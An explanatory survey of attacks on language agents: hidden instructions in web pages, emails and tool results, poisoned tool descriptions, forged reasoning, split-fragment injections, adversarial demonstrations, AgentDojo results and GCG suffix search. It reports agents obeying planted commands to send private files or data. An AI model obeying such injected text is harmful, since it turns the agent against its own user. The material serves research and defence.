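# Adversarial attacks on what language agents perceive: manipulated inputs and adversarial demonstrations

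## What a language agent takes in, and who can tamper with it

A language agent is a software system in which a language model repeatedly reads information from its surroundings, decides what to do, and acts through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line until it finishes a task. Agents now compare prices, answer email, repair software and fill in forms, all of which require reading material that other people wrote. In an adversarial attack on an agent's perception, the attacker changes something the agent will read or see so that the agent acts in the attacker's interest, without altering the model or the user's request.

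Attacks on what a language agent perceives fall into two main families. Input manipulation changes an observation, which is whatever the environment returns to the agent at a given step, such as page text, a tool result, a screenshot, or a message. An adversarial demonstration is a worked example that an attacker has altered or invented so that the model mishandles a later, untouched input. Both work because of how an agent assembles its model's input.

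### One step of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow much the same cycle. For example, a user might ask a shopping agent for cheap, comfortable T-shirts for the summer. The program around the model first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools with their descriptions, and the user's request. In Codex, every item in this initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The text then becomes tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word. The model generates new tokens from these, which are turned back into either an answer for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to open the shop's search page.

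The model cannot open a web page itself, so the surrounding program opens it, appends the result to the prompt as a new observation, and queries the model again. With search results in its prompt, the model may generate tool calls to open a particular listing, then the reviews, then the checkout. The cycle ends when the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call.

Each new query contains the entire old prompt, with the latest items added at the end. A sentence that an attacker planted on a product page the agent opened at its second step is therefore still in the prompt at the ninth, when the model decides whether to pay. The sentence drops out only when the history grows too long and the program replaces that history with a condensed version, which can preserve the sentence's effect without its exact wording.

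A web page can enter the prompt as text, as an image, or as both. The browser tool described in OpenClaw's *Browser agent tools* returns either a text outline of the page's interface elements or a screenshot. Anthropic's own browser agent reads the page's structure alongside the screenshot, according to the company's *Build production agents with computer use*. The text can include material that a human visitor never sees. *AgentLSD* (2026), a framework for planting traps in the challenges used to test AI security agents, uses the term "perception channel" for the way an agent can observe a trap. It lists hidden elements, accessibility labels, comments and metadata in the page's code among the places where a trap can be planted.

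Screenshots go through a different conversion. According to Anthropic's *Vision* documentation, its Claude models process an image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, each counted as one visual token. A screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels gives 69 columns and 39 rows of patches, or 2,691 tokens on recent models. Those patches include words printed on a product photograph but not a comment hidden in the page's code. Metadata stored in the image file never reaches Claude. Whether tampering has any effect therefore depends partly on which conversion the agent's builder chose.

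Whatever remains after conversion goes into the context, which is the whole sequence of text and images the model receives before it produces its next output. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) lists system instructions, tools, external data, examples and message history among its parts. It also describes agents that write notes to storage and load them back into the context later.

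These parts come from sources that deserve very different degrees of trust. The model's developer is usually trusted most, followed by the operator who deploys the agent, then the user, and finally the outside environment. Yet Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that tool outputs typically enter the context without any explicit marking of trust. Codex does label tool results as such, but the label is part of the same sequence as the results, and it helps only if the model has been trained to act on it. In its *Computer use tool* documentation, Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

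Some of an agent's context consists of examples that show the model how to do a task. Learning from these examples is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training. If a prompt contains three customer reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth review with nothing after it, the model will usually supply the missing word. Each completed example is called a demonstration. For an agent, a demonstration may be much longer, such as a task together with all the steps that completed it. Anthropic strongly advises developers to provide examples, and for repeatable tasks on a computer its documentation suggests including screenshots and tool calls from successful runs. Demonstrations are therefore an ordinary part of an agent's context, and someone has to write, collect or retrieve them.

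### Perception, brain and action

*A Trembling House of Cards?* (Mo, Liao and colleagues, February 2024) was an early attempt to map where language agents can be attacked. It divides an agent into three components. Perception takes in text, images and sound. The brain reasons and plans, and has two kinds of memory: working memory, which the paper equates with in-context learning, and long-term memory, which covers both an external store of records and what the model's weights retain from training. Action covers tool use and, for robots, movement. The paper then describes twelve ways to attack a hypothetical assistant called ULTRON, with input manipulation listed under perception and adversarial demonstrations under working memory.

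The T-shirt request is their example. In their first scenario, a malicious seller rewrites the product description, adds phrases such as "Best Seller" or "Discounted", and floods the shop with fake reviews. In the second, the seller edits the product photographs so that a poor shirt resembles a better one, or hides a message in the image background that the model can read but people cannot see. In both scenarios, the agent recommends a shirt that is worse or more expensive than the alternatives. An important difference is that flattering text and fake reviews only falsify the evidence, while a hidden message can tell the agent which shirt to pick. Placing such instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else is known as indirect prompt injection.

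In this position paper, Mo and colleagues argue that these scenarios are plausible, citing earlier attacks on plain language models, but they ran no experiments on ULTRON. Such an agent did not exist as a product in early 2024, but one does now. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a desktop assistant that navigates websites, reads pages, clicks, types and fills in forms.

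The two families of attack target different components and work differently. A doctored listing corrupts what the agent has to judge, while a doctored demonstration corrupts how the agent judges it. In the second case, someone who inspected the listing afterwards would find nothing wrong. But the model receives perception and working memory as a single context, and in both cases the attacker has written part of it. The boundary between the two components is loose enough that other researchers draw it elsewhere. *AI Agents Under Threat* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three components but lists the "in-context attack", which relies on harmful demonstrations, as a threat to perception.

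Chu would object to grouping the families together. In his view, sorting attacks by type obscures which part of the system needs protecting, since a filter on tool results cannot detect a false record in the agent's memory. This objection is fair when deciding where to install a filter. It applies less to a check on the assembled context, where the tampered listing and the tampered example both appear as text just before the model reads them.

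Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) have since proposed a broader classification in *AI Agent Traps*. They define a trap as content in a web page or other digital resource engineered to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent. They sort traps by target into six classes: content injection (perception), semantic manipulation (reasoning), cognitive state (memory and learning), behavioural control (action), systemic (the joint behaviour of many agents) and human-in-the-loop (the person supervising the agent). They describe the last two as more theoretical than the rest. The table applies both schemes to the same kinds of tampering.

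| What the attacker tampers with | Mo and colleagues (2024) | Franklin and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a product image | Perception | Content injection |
| Slanted description that gives no orders | Perception | Semantic manipulation |
| Worked examples in the context | Working memory | Cognitive state |
| Documents in a store the agent searches | Long-term memory | Cognitive state |
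| Tool documentation that tells the agent to send out private data | Action | Behavioural control |

The largest change is to slanted content, which the 2024 scheme groups with hidden instructions because the agent perceives both. The 2026 scheme separates them because slanted content influences the agent's conclusions and can pass a filter for commands. Franklin and colleagues also put poisoned demonstrations in the same class as poisoned memory. This makes sense for an agent that saves its past tasks and retrieves them as examples, since a false record then becomes a false demonstration. They concede that the classes overlap and that one attack may use several mechanisms.

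### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

A threat model specifies what an attacker can do, and attack results are hard to interpret without one. Chu describes attackers by their position, knowledge, goal and persistence.

The T-shirt seller can write one listing, upload its pictures and perhaps buy some reviews, but has no access to the shop's software, the agent or the user's request. Most attackers on real platforms are similarly limited. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), which tests agents on copies of six well-known websites, concentrates on text because outsiders typically control only what users can edit, such as comments, posts and emails. One of its illustrations puts the attack in the location field of a calendar event. Other attackers control different inputs. The supplier of a tool writes the description that the agent reads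 before using it, and Mo and colleagues imagine a search function with an instruction slipped into its documentation to pass on the user's browsing history. A contributor to a shared collection of examples controls demonstrations. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or harmful records into the store from which an agent later retrieves.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients (calculations of how small changes to the input would change the output). A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. The seller usually knows even less, because they don't know which agents visit the page. They can develop the text against another agent and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on a model, task or system it wasn't made for.

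The attacker's knowledge of the defence also matters. An attack designed to beat a particular defence is called an adaptive attack, and tests that leave such attacks out can make a system look more secure than it is. The US standards agency NIST found in January 2025 that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks far better than its predecessor, but that the success rate rose sharply once testers developed new attacks for that particular model.

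Security specialists commonly distinguish attacks on confidentiality, which expose private data, attacks on integrity, which change what the agent does, and attacks on availability, which stop the service from working. The seller attacks integrity by seeking a sale that the user would not otherwise have made, but could also use the listing to ask the agent for the user's home address, which would be an attack on confidentiality. Franklin and colleagues expect commercial actors to seek hidden endorsements, criminals to seek data, and states to spread misinformation.

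Attacks also differ in how long their effect lasts. In the simplest case, the agent reads the doctored listing and recommends the shirt at once. The text may also stay in the context and influence a purchase several steps later in the same session. If the agent saves a note that this brand offers the best value, the note can affect its recommendations weeks later, when the user asks for socks. Chu considers this last pattern especially dangerous because the harmful note looks ordinary both when the agent saves it and when the agent reads it back, and no single session contains evidence of both events.

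Jailbreaking and training-data tampering are related problems with different threat models. In jailbreaking, a user tries to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules, so the attacker is the person giving the orders. In the attacks described above, the attacker is a third party and the user is normally the victim. Adversarial demonstrations, which rely on forged conversations between agents, can be an exception. In the scenarios that Mo and colleagues give, a malicious user uploads the examples and the organisation running the agents suffers, though the mechanism is the same when the examples come from an outsider. Tampering with training data differs more, because it changes the model's weights before the agent runs and leaves nothing suspicious in the context for a defender to find, except perhaps the phrase that triggers it.

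### Counting successes

Researchers usually report the outcome of such attacks as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal. Suppose that the seller's listing comes up in 200 shopping sessions and the agent buys the shirt in 10 of them. The rate is 10/200, or 5% per attempt. (If the agent would have bought the shirt in 4 of those sessions anyway, the tampering accounts for only 6 of the sales, a correction that matters most for attacks that merely slant the evidence.)

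A seller can wait for more than one customer. If each session independently had the same 5% chance of a sale, the probability of at least one sale would be about 40% after ten sessions (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about 92% after fifty. Real attempts are seldom independent. The listing might always fool the agent for one request in twenty and never for the others, and then repeating a randomly chosen request ten times would leave the chance of a sale at 5%.

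In an early evaluation by the US AI Safety Institute, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success on every task, two attempts would have been enough to reach about 82%. So repetition helped the attacker, but some tasks must have been much harder to hijack than others.

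An attack's reported success rate also depends on how success is defined. Franklin and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple injected instructions partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but achieved the attacker's full goal far less often. An evaluator can also record only whether a model has ever failed. NIST helped to analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, though the success rate per attempt could still have been very low.

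## Instructions hidden in pages, messages and tool results

An agent that summarises email has to read the whole message, including any requests in it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a simulated email client running on Microsoft's Phi-3-medium model. The model was allowed to summarise messages and to send email when the user asked, but was told never to act on requests in the messages themselves. One message was from a colleague planning a team event, who asked for a reply with the subject "Confirm". When the user asked for a summary, the model issued the command to send that reply. The colleague wasn't attacking the system, but planting such a request on purpose is an indirect prompt injection, and an attacker can ask for much more than a confirmation.

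### One sequence for instructions and data

Most software separates commands from the data they operate on. Modern processors can mark a region of memory as data so that nothing stored there runs as a program, and database programmers have long been able to stop text entered as a customer's name from running as a command.

A language model's context is a single sequence, and the role markers that label each part are tokens in that sequence too. The model learns in training that text after a user marker usually contains instructions and text after a tool marker usually contains information, but nothing in the computation enforces this distinction.

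Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, derive a limit from this design. A model first converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and it uses the same conversion for trusted and untrusted text. The word "send" therefore starts with the same vector in a user's request and in a stranger's email. Suppose an ideal detector sees one of the model's internal vectors and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is

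½ × (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of vectors. TV is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of vectors, and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, for example, even the ideal detector is wrong 1% of the time.

The overlap is certain for single words. In later layers, however, each vector also reflects the surrounding text and the role markers, and Pant and colleagues assume an overlap there instead of deriving it. The formula also doesn't give the size of the error in a real model, and the theorem doesn't apply to systems in which a separate program decides which tool calls may go ahead. It shows that the model alone can't guarantee protection against injections, which is a weaker claim than that injections can't be stopped.

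Zverev and colleagues measured how well actual models keep the two kinds of text apart. Their test gives a model a task, such as judging whether a passage is positive or negative, and a passage to work on. It then adds an unrelated question with a one-word answer that would hardly turn up otherwise. One such question asks what people call a group of crows (a "murder"). The researchers place the question once among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once in the passage, where the model should treat it as more text to judge. The separation score is

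(questions answered among the instructions but not in the passage) ÷ (questions answered among the instructions)

A model scores 0% if it answers the question wherever it appears, and 100% if it never answers a question placed in the passage. On 9,160 test cases, nine models available by early 2024 scored between 13% and 73%. GPT-4 scored 21%, so when questions it had answered elsewhere were placed in the passage, it still answered about four-fifths of them. More capable models often did worse than weaker ones from the same family, possibly because the weaker ones struggled to do two things at once.

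These scores probably exaggerate the problem for agents. The models had no dedicated place for data, so the researchers put the passage in the user's message, which chat models learn to obey. A carefully chosen prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95%, although GPT-4 had helped to write the test and still answered hundreds of misplaced questions. Additional training raised the seven open models' average score to a similar level, but it also made them less useful. They answered only 50% of the questions they should have answered, down from 68%.

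In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether marking text as tool output changes how a model represents it. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify a token's role from the model's internal activity. The training text was the same web text wrapped in the markers for five roles (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, and tool output), so the probes could learn only the effect of the marker. The researchers then marked user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. The way these messages were written outweighed their label. In all four models tested, the probes gave a probability of 76–88% that the messages were user text and at most 20% that they were tool output.

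This confusion also predicted whether agents followed injected commands. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise web pages containing a command to upload a private file. The command stayed the same, but the text around it came from 212 templates, some of which claimed that the user had written the command. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose from 2% when the probes scored the command lowest as user text to 70% when they scored it highest.

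In another experiment, Ye and colleagues added a passage imitating the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Ordinary injections had succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on most of the models, but forged reasoning raised the rates to 56–70%. In chat tests of the same technique, absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), while rewriting the forgery in a different style cut its success from 61% to 10%. The researchers conclude that models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks rather than by tracking where text came from. They probed only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may represent roles differently.

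Some researchers have tried to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model instead. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the vector of every data token by a fixed amount, so that "send" has a different starting vector in an email than in an instruction. Learning two separate vectors for each token would double the size of the model's table of token vectors and require training text with a role label on every token. The rotation avoids the extra parameters, but the surrounding program still has to identify which tokens are data.

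### From a web page to a tool call

In September 2026, Saxton (*Hidden prompts in web content*, 2026) used a fake council page about bin collections to test which hidden instructions survive a page's conversion into text. The page listed collection days and an annual charge of £52. It also contained six instructions for AI readers to write a file, run a command, create a task, email Saxton's configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell him the service was free.

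Saxton hid one instruction in each of five places: a comment in the page's code, a block styled not to display, white text on a white background, the text description of an image, and a single-pixel element. He put a sixth in a visible note to AI assistants. He then asked his own agents about the bins.

Before the model read the page, an extractor reduced its code to plain text. Such extractors keep a page's text and ignore its styling, so the undisplayed block, the white text and the tiny element came through along with the visible note. The extractor dropped the comment and the image description because it doesn't treat them as page text. In the model's context, the other four instructions looked no different from the collection days.

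If the model had then produced a call to send the configuration files, the surrounding program would have received a correctly formed request from its own agent and, without a further check, carried it out with Saxton's permissions. The attacker doesn't need to break into the email account, because the agent already has access.

Saxton asked for the price in three ways: from his phone, through a set-up like the one his scheduled jobs use, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files and send email. Each time, the agent gave the correct price, reported the page's four instructions as untrusted text and ignored them. He then checked and found no new file, task, email or agent. The test used only one page, with openly worded instructions, and Saxton does not rely on the result. A separate program in his system blocks any agent that has read a web page from writing, sending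 or running anything.

An agent that works from a screenshot would have seen only the visible note, while one that reads image descriptions could have picked up an instruction that Saxton's extractor dropped. An attacker who doesn't know which agents will visit can put the same instruction in several places.

### What the attacker must control

Attacks through visible page text require the least access, often only an account or a product listing. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that controls only the text about its own product. A GPT-5 assistant helped simulated users choose among three options. The text attached to one option contained general directions to keep that option in focus, connect it with whatever the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps.

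The directions raised the share of users who authorised that option by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments, compared with neutral text. The company never saw any private information, because the assistant supplied the personal reasons. But the users were also language models, so the size of the effect on people is unknown.

To hide elements in a page, an attacker usually needs control over the page's code, not just access to a text box. They can use their own site, a site they have broken into, or a platform that accepts formatted content from its members. The advantage for the attacker is that human visitors and moderators are unlikely to notice anything.

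An attacker needs only the victim's address to send an agent instructions by email. Ye and colleagues cite a demonstration in which an emailed invitation let attackers locate a person, extract data and turn on a boiler. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, in which crafted emails led an assistant to send out sensitive files without the user noticing. Attackers can also hide instructions in a document, then share it with the victim or place it where the agent will search.

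An attacker can target a coding agent through a code repository by owning the project, contributing to it, or posting a comment that the agent later reads. Some text there addresses AI readers for ordinary reasons. Saxton found two examples in autumn 2026, one in a project's README file and the other in a company's technical documentation, which told any AI reading it to fetch an index file first. A coding agent often has to follow such directions to use the software correctly, so it can't ignore every instruction it finds.

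Tool results include all of these, along with records that few people would think of as messages. The attacker may control just one field of a result. For example, anyone who sends a small payment can write the accompanying note, and the recipient's banking agent will read that note when it lists recent transactions. An attacker who runs the tool controls the entire result.

Instructions are harder to plant in tool descriptions, because the attacker has to publish a tool or alter an existing one, and someone has to connect it to the agent. Many agents now get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside suppliers provide tools along with their names, descriptions and input formats. The descriptions stay in the agent's context for the whole session, so a poisoned one can influence the agent even if it never opens a malicious page.

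### From early demonstrations to AgentDojo

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, an attack on applications built around language models. Several of their demonstrations used a mock search engine running on GPT-4. In one, they placed an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article and linked a second instruction to a particular search query, so the text on the page only had to start the attack. In another, the model decoded and followed an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. They also put an instruction in an image for LLaVA, a model that accepts pictures, which they believed was the first visual prompt injection. They showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it worked.

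Later researchers adapted the idea to agents that operate websites. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, describe the Environmental Injection Attack as placing instructions in inconspicuous elements of a page's code to make a web agent give away sensitive data. Web agents are useful targets because they often handle users' personal details while filling in forms. The attacks that followed automated the writing of the malicious page code.

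*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave researchers a common test for comparing models and defences on practical tasks. It has four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Together they contain 74 tools and 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. Each environment also has several attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker or forwarding a security code. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 629 security cases.

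While doing the user's task, the agent comes across injected text in a place where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as an email or a web page. A short program then checks the state of the environment to see whether the email was sent or the money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might fool the judge too.

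AgentDojo reports three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal. An agent can score low on utility under attack without obeying the attacker, for instance if the injected text confuses it and it gives up.

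The main attack in 2024 was a short message telling the agent to complete another task before the original one. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 48% of cases when it addressed the model and the user by name. Leaving out the names made little difference, but using a wrong name cut the rate to about 23%. Success ranged from 92% in the Slack environment, where the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned, to 0% for a travel goal that required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's details. More capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried.

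Researchers still use the benchmark, and it has grown. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, count more than 900 combinations of user task and attacker goal. Small open models still do very badly on it. Zhu and colleagues tested nine of them, with up to 32 billion parameters, against 576 attacks each in the banking environment. Between 82% and 100% of the attacks succeeded per attempt, and in most of those cases the agent complied as soon as it read the injected text.

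Larger commercial models have improved, but how much depends on where the text is placed. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave 13 models a tool under the attacker's control. They added the same text to either the tool's result or its description and changed nothing else. The table gives the success rate per attempt for three of the models.

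| Model | Position of the text | Banking | Slack | Travel | Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Tool result | 57.8% | 96.0% | 48.6% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Tool description | 8.9% | 4.0% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Tool result | 5.6% | 20.0% | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Tool description | 77.8% | 98.1% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Tool result | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
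| GPT-5.4 | Tool description | 18.1% | 28.6% | 40.5% | 30.4% |

A conventional test of tool results would have rated GPT-5.4 as completely resistant to this attack. Moving the injected text from tool results to tool descriptions reversed which model was safer in 35 of the 78 pairs among the 13 models, so a buyer choosing between two models could have picked the wrong one. GPT-5.4 is among the more extreme cases, though. For the typical model, testing descriptions as well as results raised the highest measured success rate by only 1.4 percentage points.

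The newer models may have produced these results because developers trained them to distrust commands in tool results, which most benchmarks test. An agent can't distrust tool descriptions as much, because it needs them to know how its tools work. The experiment doesn't show whether this is the reason.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

A poisoned description can affect tools other than the one it describes. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a banking agent with a tool for backing up account information. The attacker adds a line to the backup tool's description claiming that the agent must email the account details to a certain address before any transfer. When the user asks for a transfer, the agent sends the details with its ordinary email tool. It never calls the backup tool, so a check on the tools it used would find nothing wrong.

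Shi and colleagues tested the attack in AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They poisoned rarely used tools to target frequently used ones, such as the tool for sending money. Five existing defences were only partly effective, and agents still completed most of the users' tasks, so users had little reason to be suspicious. But the researchers altered about 40% of the tools in each environment, and an attacker who supplied one tool out of forty would have less influence. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

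Other attacks leave the agent's sequence of actions intact and change only the inputs it gives its tools. In *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026), Dai, Sun and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a summary of a project report. The description of the file-reading tool leads the agent to request a private login key instead of the report, and the tool reads that file as specified. The same technique could replace the recipient's account number in a payment tool.

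Length is a practical constraint on such attacks. Dai and colleagues found that earlier methods succeeded in up to 81% of cases, but the most successful one produced tool descriptions about 40 times as long as ordinary ones. When they limited the length, its success rate fell to 31%. Their own method makes small changes to an existing description and refines them by repeatedly testing how an agent responds. With descriptions of about 70 tokens, it made agents call the chosen tool with the attacker's values in 95% of cases on average. This rate was measured after the refinement, with the attacker's imitation of a legitimate tool already available to the agent.

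Zhou and colleagues found that simpler tool poisoning can lose its effect as a task goes on. They gave an agent a malicious translation tool whose description contained an instruction to use it whenever a certain corrupted string appeared. They placed the string in another tool's output at different points in a 20-round task, with 20 runs for each point. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, failed to respond to the string even at the start of the task. The much larger Qwen-2.5-72B responded in some early rounds but almost never in later ones.

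The description stayed in the context throughout. When Zhou and colleagues began the small model's reasoning with a few words about the corrupted text, the model chose the malicious tool about 90% of the time across the rounds. The model had apparently stopped connecting the string with the instruction, and they then optimised the string so that the model would write those words itself. High success rates from short tests may therefore overstate what a crude attack would achieve in a long session, at least with older models like these.

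### Instructions split into fragments

All of these attacks put a complete instruction somewhere in the context. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would assemble one from pieces. They split each instruction into two fragments, such as one mentioning a confidential report and another mentioning a recipient outside the organisation. They scattered the fragments through thousands of tokens of filler and added a cue telling the agent to find the pieces, combine them and act on the result. Neither the fragments nor the cue were allowed to contain the complete instruction.

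The researchers tested seven models in email, GitHub and Slack environments, with 81 combinations of user task and attacker goal for each model. For each combination, an automated search ran the agent up to 129 times. One language model graded how close each attempt came to succeeding, and another used the grade and comments to rewrite the fragments and the cue. The reported rates are therefore the share of combinations where the search found a version that worked, and they are a poor guide to the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

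With 8,000 tokens of filler, the search succeeded in 61.4% of cases on average. The same search with a complete instruction and no filler reached 32.8%, and fragments without any search reached 5.1%. The benefit varied widely between models. Splitting the instruction raised the rate for Qwen-3.6-27B from 10% to 72% but barely changed it for GPT-4.1 (57% to 58%). For Ministral-3-14B, an existing attack with a complete instruction worked better than the fragments. GPT-5.6-Luna was by far the most resistant, at 9%.

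To find out which part of the method mattered, Lee and colleagues ran new searches on the four models with the largest gains, with and without filler.

| | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Fragments and cue | 0.0% | 75.3% |

Filler had no effect on how well a complete instruction worked, but the fragments never worked without it. Earlier research had found that models sometimes comply with a harmful request they have pieced together from a long text, even when they refuse the same request stated directly. This is consistent with the result, but it doesn't explain why the fragments never worked in short texts. When the researchers removed both fragments from attacks that had worked, the cue alone never succeeded, so the attacks did depend on the fragments' content.

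The fragments can also arrive in separate tool results. With 16,000 tokens of filler divided among the results, the attack succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, although this version repeated each fragment three times and added a note encouraging the agent to remember related information. It worked at least some of the time on six of the seven models and never on GPT-5.6-Luna. A filter that checks one result at a time would never process the whole instruction at once. It could still detect the cue, because text in an email or Slack message that tells an agent to collect labelled pieces and act on them is suspicious on its own.

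## Automatic search for adversarial text

Automated searches produced both Dai and colleagues' poisoned tool descriptions and Lee and colleagues' fragments. The search software tried many wordings on an agent and kept the ones that worked best. Before language agents existed, researchers used similar searches to attack text classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and not spam.

An attacker might try to make a classifier of film reviews label "The plot is awful" as positive instead of negative. A character attack might replace the "l" in "awful" with the digit "1". People still read the same word, but that spelling may not have appeared in the classifier's training data. A word attack might replace "awful" with "dire", which keeps the meaning but may have less effect on the classifier's decision. In both attacks, the attacker tries different swaps, keeps the one that most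 reduces the probability of "negative", and repeats this until the label changes or they reach a limit, such as three changed words. The advICL attack makes similar small changes to the worked examples in a prompt.

Attacks on classifiers and on agents are both cases of one general problem:

choose x from S so that P(y* | C(x_fixed, x)) is as large as possible

Here x is the text the attacker controls, S is the set of texts they may use, and x_fixed is the rest of the input. C is the way the surrounding program combines x and x_fixed, and y* is the output the attacker wants. For the film review, y* is the label "positive" and S contains only rewordings that keep the meaning. An attacker who posts their own comment on a web page has no meaning to preserve, so S can contain any text that fits in the comment box. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵⁰ strings of 30 tokens, far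 too many to try one by one.

### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method of searching for adversarial text, greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They built it to jailbreak chat models by appending a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a forbidden request. GCG is a white-box method because it needs the model's gradients.

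The attacker first chooses a target output. Zou and colleagues used the opening of a reply that agrees to the request and restates it, because a model that has started to comply usually continues. They didn't use a complete harmful answer, since many different answers would serve the attacker equally well. If the target didn't restate the request, the search could find a suffix that makes the model agree to do something else.

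The next step is to measure how far the model is from producing that target. If the target consists of tokens t₁ to t_H and x is the whole input, including the suffix, the loss is

L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The loss is 0 if the model is certain to produce the target and rises as the target becomes less likely.

The gradient then gives an estimate of how the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary were placed at each position in the suffix. These estimates take little compute but are rough, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a whole token is a large one. The algorithm therefore uses them only to shortlist the most promising tokens for each position. It picks a batch of swaps from the shortlists at random, runs the model on each to calculate the exact loss, keeps the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats the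 process from the new string.

Suppose that the suffix is "lamp river seven" and the model currently gives the target a probability of 1%. The shortlists contain two tokens for each position, or six possible swaps, and the algorithm samples three of them. (The words and numbers here are invented.)

| Swap tried | Exact loss | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 1.0% |
| "lamp" to "stone" | 4.9 | 0.7% |
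| "river" to "chair" | 3.9 | 2.0% |
| "seven" to "cloud" | 4.4 | 1.2% |

All three swaps look helpful based on the gradient, but "stone" makes the suffix worse. The algorithm keeps "lamp chair seven" and calculates new gradients, because the best token for one position depends on its neighbours. After hundreds of rounds, the suffix usually looks like nonsense.

GCG combined ideas from earlier attacks. HotFlip (2017) had already used gradients to choose swaps, and AutoPrompt (2020) applied them to prompts. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG tests swaps across the whole suffix. On the open model Vicuna, this difference raised the share of exactly reproduced targets from 25% to 88% for the same number of model runs.

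### Searching for a tool call

An attack on an agent has to cause an action, which makes each part of the search harder. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, by Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, adapted GCG to the AgentDojo benchmark. Tool calls are hard to use as the target of the search because they are long and one wrong bracket makes them useless. The researchers got better results by targeting a sentence in which the agent announces the action, such as saying that it will delete the files. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent then carried out the action.

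The attacker also knows only part of the context. A seller, for example, can see their own listing but not the user's request or the agent's standing instructions. One solution is to optimise a single string over many possible contexts. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a way to do this for web pages. The software converts each page into the form the agent would receive, with instructions and a user goal, and splits the result at the point where the attacker could insert text. The search then minimises the total loss across all these contexts.

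The string must also reach the model intact. A search works with tokens, but the attacker posts text, which the agent's software may split into different tokens when other text surrounds it. Hofer and colleagues rejected any token sequence that changed when they converted it to text and back. They also allowed only plain printable characters, so that the string would pass unchanged through the data formats that tools use.

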